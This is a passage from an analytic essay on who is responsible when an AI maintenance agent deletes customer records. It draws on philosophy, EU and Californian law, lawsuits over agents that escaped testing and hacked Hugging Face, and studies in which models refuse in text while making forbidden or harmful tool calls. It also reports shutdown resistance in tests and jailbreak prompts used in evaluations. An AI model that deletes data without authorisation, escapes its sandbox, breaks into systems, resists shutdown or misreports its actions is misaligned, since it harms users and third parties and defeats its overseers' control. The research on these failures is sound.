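An engineer could reasonably choose to have the subagents vote on each condition. If each subagent judges each condition correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, one subagent gets all three conditions right with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. A majority of three gets a single condition right 97.2% of the time and all three right about 92% of the time. But subagents that share a model are unlikely to make independent errors, and for an irreversible action it would be safer to let any single "no" block the deletion.

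Pettit argues that groups with a purpose come under pressure to keep their views consistent over time. A party that announces in March that it will not raise taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence, risks ridicule if it votes on other spending in September without regard to those commitments. A group that disciplines itself to stay consistent is an intentional subject, with beliefs and intentions of its own that it acts on. The test is rational unity, which requires a group that believes p and learns that p implies q to come to believe q or give up one of those two beliefs. If the group wants a result and believes an action will achieve it, it must also tend to take that action, other things being equal.

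Pettit accepts that the members' judgments, together with their readiness to follow the procedure, determine the group's judgments. The group's view can still be the opposite of every member's. In the voting example, it would be natural to say that the system decided to delete the account, but wrong to say that subagent A, B or C did. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) uses experiments on 12 tasks to study the separate question of how often real teams of agents act worse than their members.

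In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that groups and AI systems can both be non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society, and asks whether either could bear responsibility itself. The parallel is weaker for membership. The members of Pettit's groups accept their procedure, either by voting for it or by staying when they could leave or object. A subagent normally cannot see the count, contest the rule or resign. An engineer wrote the rule, and an engineer could reverse the outcome by changing one line, even if the three subagents gave the same answers.

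The company's actual agent held no vote, and its planner's model did produce a command to delete. The system also does poorly on rational unity, because no single call included both the company's rule and the subscription status, and the system never drew the obvious conclusion. Pettit expects rationality only within feasible limits, but one more query was well within them. A supporter of the system view can still say that the assembly caused the deletion, but it is harder to say that it was unified enough to count as an agent.

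### A system that nobody asked

The company's employee asked a chat product, not the maintenance agent, about deleting records. If the two are different systems, the maintenance agent made no promise. It may have had values in the sense that its files included a rule against unauthorised deletion, but the company wrote that rule. Like a new employee who has just received a staff handbook, the agent would have been given rules without yet promising anything.

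The missing element, in Pettit's account, is the ability to avow beliefs and intentions and then answer for failing to live up to them, which distinguishes a person from a mere intentional subject. Groups can have this ability too, which is why people may criticise a political party for incoherent promises but not the general public for incoherent answers to an opinion poll. A party has a way of deciding which statements count as its own, and those statements constrain what it does next. An announcement by its spokesperson binds the party in a way that a member's saying the same thing over dinner does not.

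The chat answer was more like the remark over dinner. No code carried it into the maintenance agent, and nothing the agent did depended on it. To get a stated value from the system, the company would have to ask the assembled agent, with the planner's instructions, memory file and tool list in place. Even that answer would come from a single call, which might not have the text that later calls receive. It would also describe the agent only until someone changed the memory file or the approval rule. The answer would bind the system only if the company built it in, for example by making the harness refuse any deletion without a recorded authorisation.

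So a system can have a stated value only if someone asks it about its values or its designers designate a statement as speaking for it. The maintenance agent met neither condition. Its deletion still broke the company's own rule, and an investigator can say so without finding that the agent contradicted a stated value. The say-do gap between the chat answer and the deletion is then a gap between two systems, so it isn't evidence that the maintenance agent was insincere.

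### Who deleted the records

If the whole system is the actor, the maintenance agent deleted the records. The planner's model produced the command, but other parts of the agent shaped its input and let the command through. The agent broke one of the company's rules, but not the promise in the chat window, because a different system had made that promise.

This verdict fits the causes better than one that names only the planner's model, and the company can use it to decide what to test. A promising result for the model in another harness would not show that the agent is safe, and the company should repeat its tests whenever it replaces a model, edits the memory file or changes a permission. If the planner's model deleted without checking in every harness, most of this verdict's advantage would disappear, because the model alone would explain nearly everything.

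The verdict that the whole system acted is least useful to the customers, because an agent system has no money to compensate them and the company can dissolve it by deleting a folder. A bank that makes a bad loan still has directors, assets and a legal duty to answer letters.

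## The view that each call is a separate actor

The parts of the maintenance agent are only loosely connected. The planner and the search subagent exchanged two messages, and the session that produced the memory note had ended three weeks before either of them started. Because so little passes between these parts, someone might conclude that each is a separate actor. In the strict version of this view, every call is an actor. A looser and more popular version treats all the calls in one conversation as a single actor.

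### Chalmers's four candidates

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers asks what a chatbot user is talking to. He considers the model, a hardware instance, a virtual instance and a thread, and rejects all but the thread. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out his reasons in *Where is the Mind?*

The model is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across contexts to have one set of beliefs and desires. A hardware instance, meaning a particular set of chips running the model, does process text, but one conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware. This is closer to what the user is talking to, but some products switch models mid-conversation,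 and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Congdon's blog post on the paper quotes Chalmers's definition of this relation, in which one instance succeeds another if it receives the other's conversational history, including the latest input and output, as its context. Chalmers does not think a thread is unreal just because no single machine runs the whole thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which remains the same cart from page to page even though it runs on many machines.

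Chalmers calls threads quasi-agents, meaning only that an observer can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs and desires. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat is also a quasi-agent in this sense.

In the company's agent, the planner's four calls form one thread, because the harness added each result to the previous input and sent the whole text back. The subagent's calls form a second thread, the session that produced the memory note is a third, and the chat is a fourth. Using the planner's model for the search would not have reduced the number of threads, because the subagent would still have started with a fresh context.

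Chalmers draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which some people have one self at work and another at home. Suppose a man promises at home never to delete a file, and his work self, who doesn't remember the promise, deletes it the next morning. We might blame whoever arranged the split, but we would hardly accuse the work self of breaking a promise. In the same way, a promise in the chat thread does not bind the planner's thread, which received no record of it. People stay bound by promises they have forgotten, but only because we take them to be the same person who promised, and the thread view denies that the planner's thread is the same actor as the chat thread.

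The successor relation is vague about when a summary continues a thread. Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version, and a planner that continues from a two-page summary is presumably still the same thread. The memory note was also a summary of an earlier session, but a much shorter one. Chalmers would need to draw a line somewhere between the two-page summary and the note.

### How finely to divide a conversation

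The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that each step in a conversation is a separate processing event, connected to the next only by the transcript, so not even a thread persists. He compares the user to a patient who sees a different doctor at every visit, with detailed notes passed from one doctor to the next.

Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the two doctors also differ in their memories and dispositions. If the second doctor were a functional duplicate of the first, they would be psychologically continuous, and two runs of one model are functional duplicates.

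Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by describing what happens inside the model. As a model processes each token, it computes vectors that later tokens draw on through attention. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). These links can carry something like an intention. When Claude had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of its own line.

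The transcript does not contain that plan. If the same model resumes on another server, it recomputes nearly the same internal states from the text, so the plan survives. A different model computes different states and may choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count a new mind whenever the model changes, while Chalmers would count one continuing thread. If the retry loop had sent the database error to the cheaper model, Chalmers could have named a single actor for both deletion commands, while Beckmann and Butlin would have named two. In fact the loop called the planner's model again, so they can agree on a single actor.

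Congdon suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist token by token, since each token comes from the context and whichever weights produced it. He expects that text would stay coherent even if two models alternated at every token. This division may be right, but it is too fine for attributing actions. A deletion command consists of many tokens, none of which deletes anything on its own. A call is the smallest unit that produces a whole command, and only a thread contains the first attempt, the error and the second attempt.

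### Agents without a stable identity

Someone could accept threads and still hold that a larger agent exists in addition to them, as a firm exists in addition to its meetings. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that language model agents are stable enough to support this view. They set four conditions. An observer must be able to tell the agent from its surroundings (identifiability). The agent must remain the same during a session (continuity) and from one session to the next (persistence). Its descriptions and actions must not contradict each other (consistency).

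Perrier and Bennett argue that language models undermine all four. The models keep no state between calls, can give different answers to the same question, and may change their behaviour after a small change of wording. They also receive everything as text, including the definition of the agent.

Memory files don't solve this problem, because stored text is only more input. When two agents run on one model and their memory stores partly overlap, it is even unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one. Perrier and Bennett also address the objection that people are inconsistent too. They reply that a person persists however anyone describes them, and a corporation persists through reliable legal practices. An agent built on a language model has neither basis for persisting.

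This argument weakens the case for treating the whole agent as the actor more than it strengthens the case for the single call. Perrier and Bennett also think that one exchange with a bare model gives an observer too little evidence to distinguish any agent from the model or the prompt, so a call has no firmer identity than the whole agent. They concede that how much the instability matters is largely an empirical question. The company could measure the instability by running the same clean-up request 20 times on a copy of the database and counting how often the agent asks before deleting.

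### Stored values and active values

Perrier and Bennett (2026) make part of this worry precise by describing an agent's state at each step in terms of four things: the text in the context window, the contents of the memory store, a set of on/off policy flags, and any documents the harness has retrieved. If nothing brings a value from the memory store into the context, that value is inactive and cannot constrain what that call produces.

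Suppose an engineer tells a support agent at the start of a long session never to copy customers' email addresses into public bug reports. After 60 calls the history is too long, and the harness replaces it with a summary of the bug, the changed files and the remaining steps. The summary omits the privacy rule, which remains only in a transcript on disk. At call 64, which never received the rule, the agent files a public report with a log extract containing 212 customer email addresses.

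If the engineer then asks whether the agent has any rule about email addresses, the harness may search the transcript, find the rule and put it back into the context. The agent will then recite it correctly. The harness finds the rule because the question mentions email addresses, but it may not find it when the request is to file a bug report. Perrier and Bennett give a similar case, in which a query about investment advice fails to retrieve an agent's safety constraints. Asking an agent about its values can therefore put into its context a value that was missing when it acted.

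Perrier and Bennett propose two scores to detect this. Both divide a run into short windows of consecutive steps. P_weak is the share of windows in which every required ingredient is active at some step, and P_strong is the share in which all of them are active at the same step. P_strong can be far lower than P_weak but never higher. If one constraint is active only at even steps and another only at odd steps, every two-step window contains both, so P_weak = 1. No step contains both, so P_strong = 0, and the agent fails every task that requires both constraints at once.

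An active value may still lose out to other pressures, as the promises in Kang and colleagues' tests sometimes did. A value can also influence a call without appearing in the text, because training leaves some values in the weights, which every call uses. A model with a strong trained habit of protecting private data might have left the addresses out without being told to. Perrier and Bennett answer that weights are not a stable enough basis, since changes in input can easily disrupt what they encode. That claim about the reliability of trained values will be truer of some models than of others. Their formal point is stronger for rules that a company or a user supplies.

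It also fits the deletion only in part, since the planner's calls lacked a fact and not a value.

### Many hands

If each thread behind the deletion is a separate actor, each may have done too little to be blamed for the whole loss. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty among public officials in 1980 and called it the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government decision that each can plausibly claim to have done or known too little to answer for the result.

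| Thread | What it produced | What its context lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Session three weeks earlier | Note that the team had approved removal | The later request to clean up live records |
| Search subagent | Count and list of 4,100 accounts | Company's rule and any mention of deletion |
| Planner | Both deletion commands | Customers' subscription status |

Thompson held that officials are still personally responsible for what they contributed, unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them. By that standard, the subagent's thread has a good excuse, because nothing in its context connected the list with a deletion. The earlier session has a weaker one, because it left out a qualification that it had. The planner's thread has the weakest, because the error about invoices was a warning. The problem of many hands is therefore milder here than in the voting example, where every subagent opposed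 the deletion and a believer in group agency would blame the group.

### Do shared weights make one actor?

Thompson's officials are different people, so one may notice what another has missed, but calls to one model tend to miss the same things. If the company gave the planner's context to a second thread of the same model, that thread would quite likely produce a similar command. It seems odd to speak of two actors who happen to make the same mistake when one set of weights explains both mistakes.

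Two actors remain separate even when their errors have the same cause. If two nurses learn a wrong dose from the same textbook and each gives it to a patient, they have made two mistakes, though a hospital that catches one should check the other at once. Similarly, shared weights are a good reason to expect similar errors from two threads, but they don't show that one thread did what the other did.

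Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reach a similar result with an example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one deters neither, so the law has to treat them as one agent. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the number of agents should be determined by their goals.

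This supports the thread view against the objection, since identical weights are not enough to make one agent. It also creates a new problem for that view, because 17 copies of a model working on one task may share a goal, and would then count as one agent no matter how separate their contexts are. Palisade Research found in tests that models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when they were told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence is thin, since the models were also told in the same sentence that they would never run again.

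On a rival view, the actor is the character that a model plays. Keeling and Street argue that a character emerges between user and model, and that it can persist through a conversation even when several model instances take turns producing its lines. They think the character is plausibly real because attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts the conversation more efficiently than describing the computation would. Their argument covers a single conversation, so it does not link the chat to the maintenance agent. Beckmann and Butlin's model-persona view might link them, because it gives weight to stable characters that a model adopts repeatedly, such as the helpful assistant that training produces. If the same assistant answered in the chat and planned the clean-up, it broke its promise. But two threads could share a character and remain separate actors, just as *Functional Selves and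 AI Welfare* (2026) allows that two systems may share one functional self and remain separate candidates for moral concern.

### The deletion on this view

If each thread is an actor, the planner's thread deleted the records and, in doing so, broke the company's rule.

On this view, no thread broke the promise, because the chat thread never had access to the database and its answer was at most a forecast of what other threads would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) considers a similar reading, in which such answers are a model's predictions about a situation it does not take itself to be in. That reading works only if the model can account for the differences between a described situation and a real task. In the company's case, those differences included a false approval and a database tool, and the forecast was wrong.

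All of these threads had ended by the time the employee read that the test accounts were gone, so the company cannot correct any of them. It can only change what later threads receive, for example by having the harness attach the subscription status to every list of accounts and the database name to every recorded approval.

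## The view that the builders and operators are the actors

When the customers find that their accounts are gone, they will complain to the company, not to the planner's model or a thread that has already ended. People who see the builders and operators as the actors think the customers are right to do so, and not only because companies have money. On this view, the software is a complex tool with no responsibility of its own, and the company used it to delete the records, much as a farmer uses a drone to spray a field.

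The developers who trained the two models, the company's engineers who wrote the harness, and the employee who waived review and asked for the clean-up all contributed to the deletion. Unlike the software, these people can explain their choices, change their behaviour and pay for damage.

### Tools with built-in purposes

The philosopher Deborah Johnson defended this position in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She argues that a moral agent acts because of its own mental states, above all an intention to act, and that computer systems have no such intentions. But she does not consider them neutral objects like rocks, because designers build purposes into them. The designer's purposes, the system's built-in tendencies and the user's purposes all contribute to what a computer system does.

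The retry loop, for example, had no intentions, but it wasn't passive either. An engineer decided that the agent should normally keep trying after an error, and the loop applied that decision to a deletion the engineer had never imagined.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reached a similar conclusion by asking how people ought to build and treat machines. She argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people own robots and determine their goals, directly or by choosing how the robots learn, so treating a robot as a responsible person misplaces the blame. She later warned, with Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, that legal personhood for AI could shield people from liability. If the maintenance agent were a legal person, the company could give it no money and let it take the blame.

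Johnson's argument depends on computers lacking intentions, so a machine with real intentions would undermine it. Such a machine would weaken Bryson's argument less, because that argument is about what people should build and whom they should hold accountable.

Neither argument shows that the software did nothing. A guard dog has beliefs and desires and can bite a visitor, but its owner is responsible for the bite. Someone could likewise accept that the maintenance agent deleted the records and still hold that only people are responsible for the deletion. This weaker view is easier to defend than the claim that only people acted, and it is compatible with much of what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say about agents' beliefs and desires.

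### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do in light of them. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict everything it will do, so he thought it would be unjust to hold them responsible for some of its actions. He also held that the machine itself cannot be responsible. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

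The deletion seems to fit. The model's developer did not know about the memory note, the engineers did not write the deletion command, and the employee did not know that 1,900 of the accounts belonged to paying customers.

But people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the details. Anyone could have predicted that an agent with permission to run any database command would sometimes delete the wrong thing, even though nobody could have predicted that it would delete the invoices first and then the accounts. Similarly, a zoo that leaves a tiger's cage open is responsible for the attack even if nobody could have guessed which visitor the tiger would choose.

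Johnson gave another reply in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), arguing that a responsibility gap would result from human choices, not from the technology's complexity. People can decide in advance who will answer for a machine, as they do when a law makes manufacturers pay for defects without proof of carelessness. Such a law protects customers but only partly answers Matthias, because a manufacturer can be made to pay without deserving blame, and there may be nobody to blame if everyone took reasonable care.

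There is also a danger of blaming the nearest person too much. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls it a "moral crumple zone" when a human operator takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The employee could be such an operator. If the company made the approval rule the default and expected staff to work quickly, most of the responsibility belongs to the managers who set those conditions.

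In the company's case, the gap is small because someone could have required approval for deletions or tested the agent on a copy of the database. It would be larger if the company had done both and a careful reviewer had approved the command because of a false summary.

### Models and systems in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides an agent much as the equation of a model plus a harness does. According to its recitals, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need other components, such as a user interface. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many different systems.

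The provider of a model or system is the person or organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The developers of the planner's model and the cheaper model are providers of general-purpose models. The company is both provider and deployer of the maintenance agent because it built the agent for its own use. If it had bought a finished agent, the seller would be the provider and the company normally only the deployer.

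Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against intrusion and report serious incidents. These duties began in 2025, but Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from August 2026.

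Most of the EU AI Act's duties for AI systems depend on what a system is for, and the heaviest apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Deployers in those areas must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Some must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that this duty applies from 2 December 2027.

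Cleaning up customer accounts is not normally a high-risk use, so the company would have few of these duties. It could have many more if it used the same agent, with identical weights and code, to reject job applicants. Regulators enforce the Act, which does not give the customers a right to compensation.

### Who pays under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If the company first used its agent in November 2026, the older rules would still apply.

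Software counts as a product, and anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as its manufacturer, so the company would be the manufacturer of the maintenance agent. The planner's model would be a component, because components include digital services that a product needs to work, such as a model on the developer's servers.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court deciding this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it enters service. The maintenance agent's weights do not change, but it arguably has this ability because it writes notes and relies on them weeks later.

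The company might reply that the defect arose only when the false note appeared. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product entered service, but not if the defect is due to software within their control. A court might have to decide whether the note is software or data. The customers could argue more simply that the design was defective from the first day because it let an unchecked note justify a deletion.

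The developer of the planner's model is liable only if the model itself was defective and made the agent defective. The developer has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the whole product, and would cite the approval rule and the memory file as evidence. Against the developer, the company would cite the model's second deletion command, which came after the error about invoices.

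If both firms are liable, a customer can claim the full amount from either without resolving that argument, and the firm that pays can then try to recover a share from the other. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer does not have to reconstruct every model call. A court must then presume the defect or the causal link once the customer shows that it is likely, although the firm can rebut the presumption.

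However, many of the 1,900 customers may get nothing under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, so business customers cannot, and lost data count only if they were not used for professional purposes. A customer who lost family photographs stored in an account would have a stronger claim than one who lost only an order history, because the company used order histories in its business and the directive's articles do not specify whose purposes matter. Customers may still have claims under their contracts.

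This law leaves a small version of Matthias's gap, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company could hardly prove that, since the PocketOS deletion had already shown what an agent with broad permissions can do to a database.

### An excuse that California removed

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule as Civil Code section 1714.46. The law firm Baker Botts connects the law with a 1979 IBM maxim, reasoning that if computers cannot be accountable but still make decisions, the people who built, modified or deployed them must be accountable instead.

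The section does not by itself make anyone liable. The California Legislature analysed the bill in light of the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A customer would therefore still have to show that the company was careless.

Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The company could argue that the model's developer shares the blame, and the developer could argue that it had no way to foresee such a misleading note. These arguments may be hard to separate from the forbidden one, because "nobody could have foreseen what the agent did" is close to "the agent did it autonomously", and much of the evidence for the two would be the same. Matthias's argument no longer works as a general excuse in California, but defendants may raise it again as a dispute about foreseeability.

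The table shows how the three laws would classify the people in the company's case.

| People | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | California's section 1714.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of the two models | Providers of general-purpose models | Makers of components | Developed the AI |
| Company | Provider and deployer of the agent | Manufacturer of the agent | Developed, modified or used the AI |
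| Employee | No separate role | No separate role | Used the AI |

### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is using the California section against OpenAI, whose agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The group sued on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

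California's computer crime law covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. The plaintiffs allege that the agents knew what they were doing, and that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. If software has no knowledge of its own, only the second allegation can succeed.

Yet Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite agents' written reasoning as evidence, some of which described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Someone who holds that only people are responsible can still use this text, because it is a warning that OpenAI's staff could have read. Whether they read it, or deliberately avoided reading it, is a separate question about their conduct. OpenAI told WIRED that the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

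California brought its own case on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and rejects talk of "rogue" AI. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

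This is the legal form of the reply to Matthias. The state has to show only that OpenAI took an unreasonable risk of something like the attack on Hugging Face, not that anyone at the company expected that attack in particular. The state's claims are still allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the state was singling the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That answer may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also suggests that the company knew about the danger.

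### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission is examining the same incident, along with cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Its AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the office considered them insufficient.

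In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details. According to a spokesperson cited by Uuk, it asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and any changes the companies had made to their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission says it has only sent requests for information and is still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that breaks the rules for models could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

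It is uncertain whether those rules apply. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts the dispute from the Euronews article. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

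Scannell's argument fits the Act's wording better. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to attack outside organisations. The exception for real-world testing also fits the case poorly, because the companies meant the tests to stay isolated. But the Commission's interpretation fits the Act's purpose better, since an escaped agent can do as much damage as one a company has sold.

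People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The violation would then lie in the company's preparations, so the Commission would not have to claim that an escape puts an agent into service. But it would still have to show that the duty to assess risks covers internal research.

None of the participants proposes that the agents themselves should answer to the Commission. They disagree about when developers must answer under this law. Even if the exemption applies, OpenAI and Anthropic could still be morally responsible for the tests and subject to other laws.

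### Whose promise it was

If only people can make promises, the answer in the chat window was not the model's promise. It was more like a description on a product label, and the firm that supplies the chat product is responsible for the answer's accuracy.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information about bereavement fares that its website chatbot had given a passenger. The airline suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

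If another firm supplied the chat product, the say-do gap in the company's case is between two organisations. The supplier's product described the model unreliably, and the company built a careless agent. Both are at fault, but neither broke a promise it had made. If the company had supplied both products and advertised the chat answer to its customers, it would be fair to accuse the company of breaking a promise.

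### What the next user needs to know

Suppose a court orders the company to pay, and a hospital that uses the planner's model in a different harness reads the judgment. The hospital learns that it might have to pay for a similar loss, but not how likely that loss is.

Naming the responsible people can also hide differences between models that matter for predicting their behavior. The three Claude models in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise had the same developer but behaved very differently, so a customer choosing between them needs information about each model.

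People who hold this view can reply that they never meant their claims about responsibility to predict behavior. After a bridge collapses, an engineer may find that other beams from the same batch of steel are likely to crack, but that prediction doesn't make the steel responsible for the collapse. Similarly, the hospital can test the planner's model, learn that it often deletes records without checking, and still hold that people are responsible for any deletion.

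They can add that responsibility gives people a reason to run such tests. Once the company knows that the model acts on weak evidence of approval, it can more easily foresee the next wrongful deletion and has less excuse for it. Predictions about a model therefore affect its users' obligations to others, even though the model has no obligations itself.

The reply succeeds for responsibility, but it means the view needs a separate account of what models and harnesses tend to do. The incentive to test also works less well when one firm controls the weights and another controls the harness. The company cannot retrain the model, and the developer may never see the memory note. Each can test its own part, but a fault that appears only when the parts work together may stay hidden until one firm shares its records with the other.

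## Whether one model's words and actions already differ

Someone who treats the whole system as the actor will expect a violation to come from how its parts combine, as the company's deletion did. Researchers can test this by removing parts. If one model with a few tools and a short loop still objects to an action and performs it anyway, no memory note, subagent or approval rule explains the mismatch.

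### A refusal and a forbidden tool call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) built a test close to this minimum. They gave six models the role of an assistant in a regulated field, such as law or pharmaceuticals, with four or five imitation tools that returned invented personal data. Users then asked for data that the assistant was not allowed to fetch. In five of the seven scenarios in each field, the user tried a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's training. In the other two, the user simply asked. The harness was little more than a loop of at most ten turns.

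The researchers scored words and actions separately. A run was safe in text (T-safe) if the closing message refused and contained none of the personal data, and safe in its tool calls (TC-safe) if the model attempted no forbidden call. A gap was a run that passed on text and failed on tool calls:

GAP = T-safe ∧ ¬TC-safe

When instructed to check authorisation before every tool call, all six models still produced runs in which they refused but had attempted a forbidden call, 219 in total out of about 4,500. When instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in 7.2% of the runs in which it refused.

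However, the refusal always came last, after the harness had put the fetched data into the model's input. The model may have looked up a record, recognised that it was private and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira accept that this may explain some cases, but they reply that in a real deployment the query would already be a violation. They also doubt that a model was merely exploring when it made a single forbidden call, as in 167 of the 219 cases. But a single call followed by a refusal is what we would expect if the model recognised the data as private only after seeing it. The model would have broken a rule by making the call, but its refusal may still be sincere.

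This explanation works less well for Lumen-bench, because Bonás and colleagues left out calls that only read data. They gave 30 models 21 generic office tools and 108 plainly unethical requests, such as hiding female applicants from a recruiter, in five languages and under several kinds of social pressure. In 16,822 of the 194,400 trials, the model made a tool call that could change something and whose arguments were not empty. A separate model, acting as judge, classed 8.57% of these trials as gap cases, in which a harmful call came with a refusal or an ethical objection. In one, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that it was illegal. When the researchers replayed the calls in a mock company, 69.26% of the gap cases changed its files, records or settings, which a refusal does not undo.

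Rates differ widely between models, so the 8.57% figure does not describe a typical one. Llama 4 Scout objected while acting harmfully in half of its 272 substantive cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in about 1% of its 97. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gap cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so they have no rate. Every model had the same tools and loop, so most of this variation must come from the models.

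The gap is real, but its exact frequency is unknown, partly because the judge also made mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 83 of the Portuguese cases by hand and disagreed with a third of the judge's gap labels. Correcting for such errors gives an estimated gap rate of 12.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. Judges from three providers agreed more closely, finding gaps in 6.9% to 8.7% of the same 607 responses.

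Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that a model's words and actions differ because safety training has mostly shaped text, while the model may select its tool calls through a partly separate process. They call this a hypothesis, since they measured only behaviour. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while putting the real value into a tool call, which fits the hypothesis. But instructions to be careful reduced forbidden tool calls in all six models, so the two processes cannot be very separate.

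### Walking into a known wall

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked inside gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to navigate a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text, collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole grid but no record of earlier steps, then reasoned and chose one of four directions. The harness therefore had no memory that could mislead the model.

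The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to estimate from the model's internal activations where it took itself to be. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. Their belief-action gap, R, is the value the model gives up by choosing action a instead of the best action for its own estimated beliefs:

R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

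T(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, g is the inferred value of a state, and E averages over the states that the probes indicate are possible. R is zero when the model chooses the best action given those beliefs and values.

Over 3,194 decisions, R averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to act before reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning brought actions closer to beliefs, even though the probes' estimates of those beliefs became less certain. The exact figures deserve little weight because the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the model's choices after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

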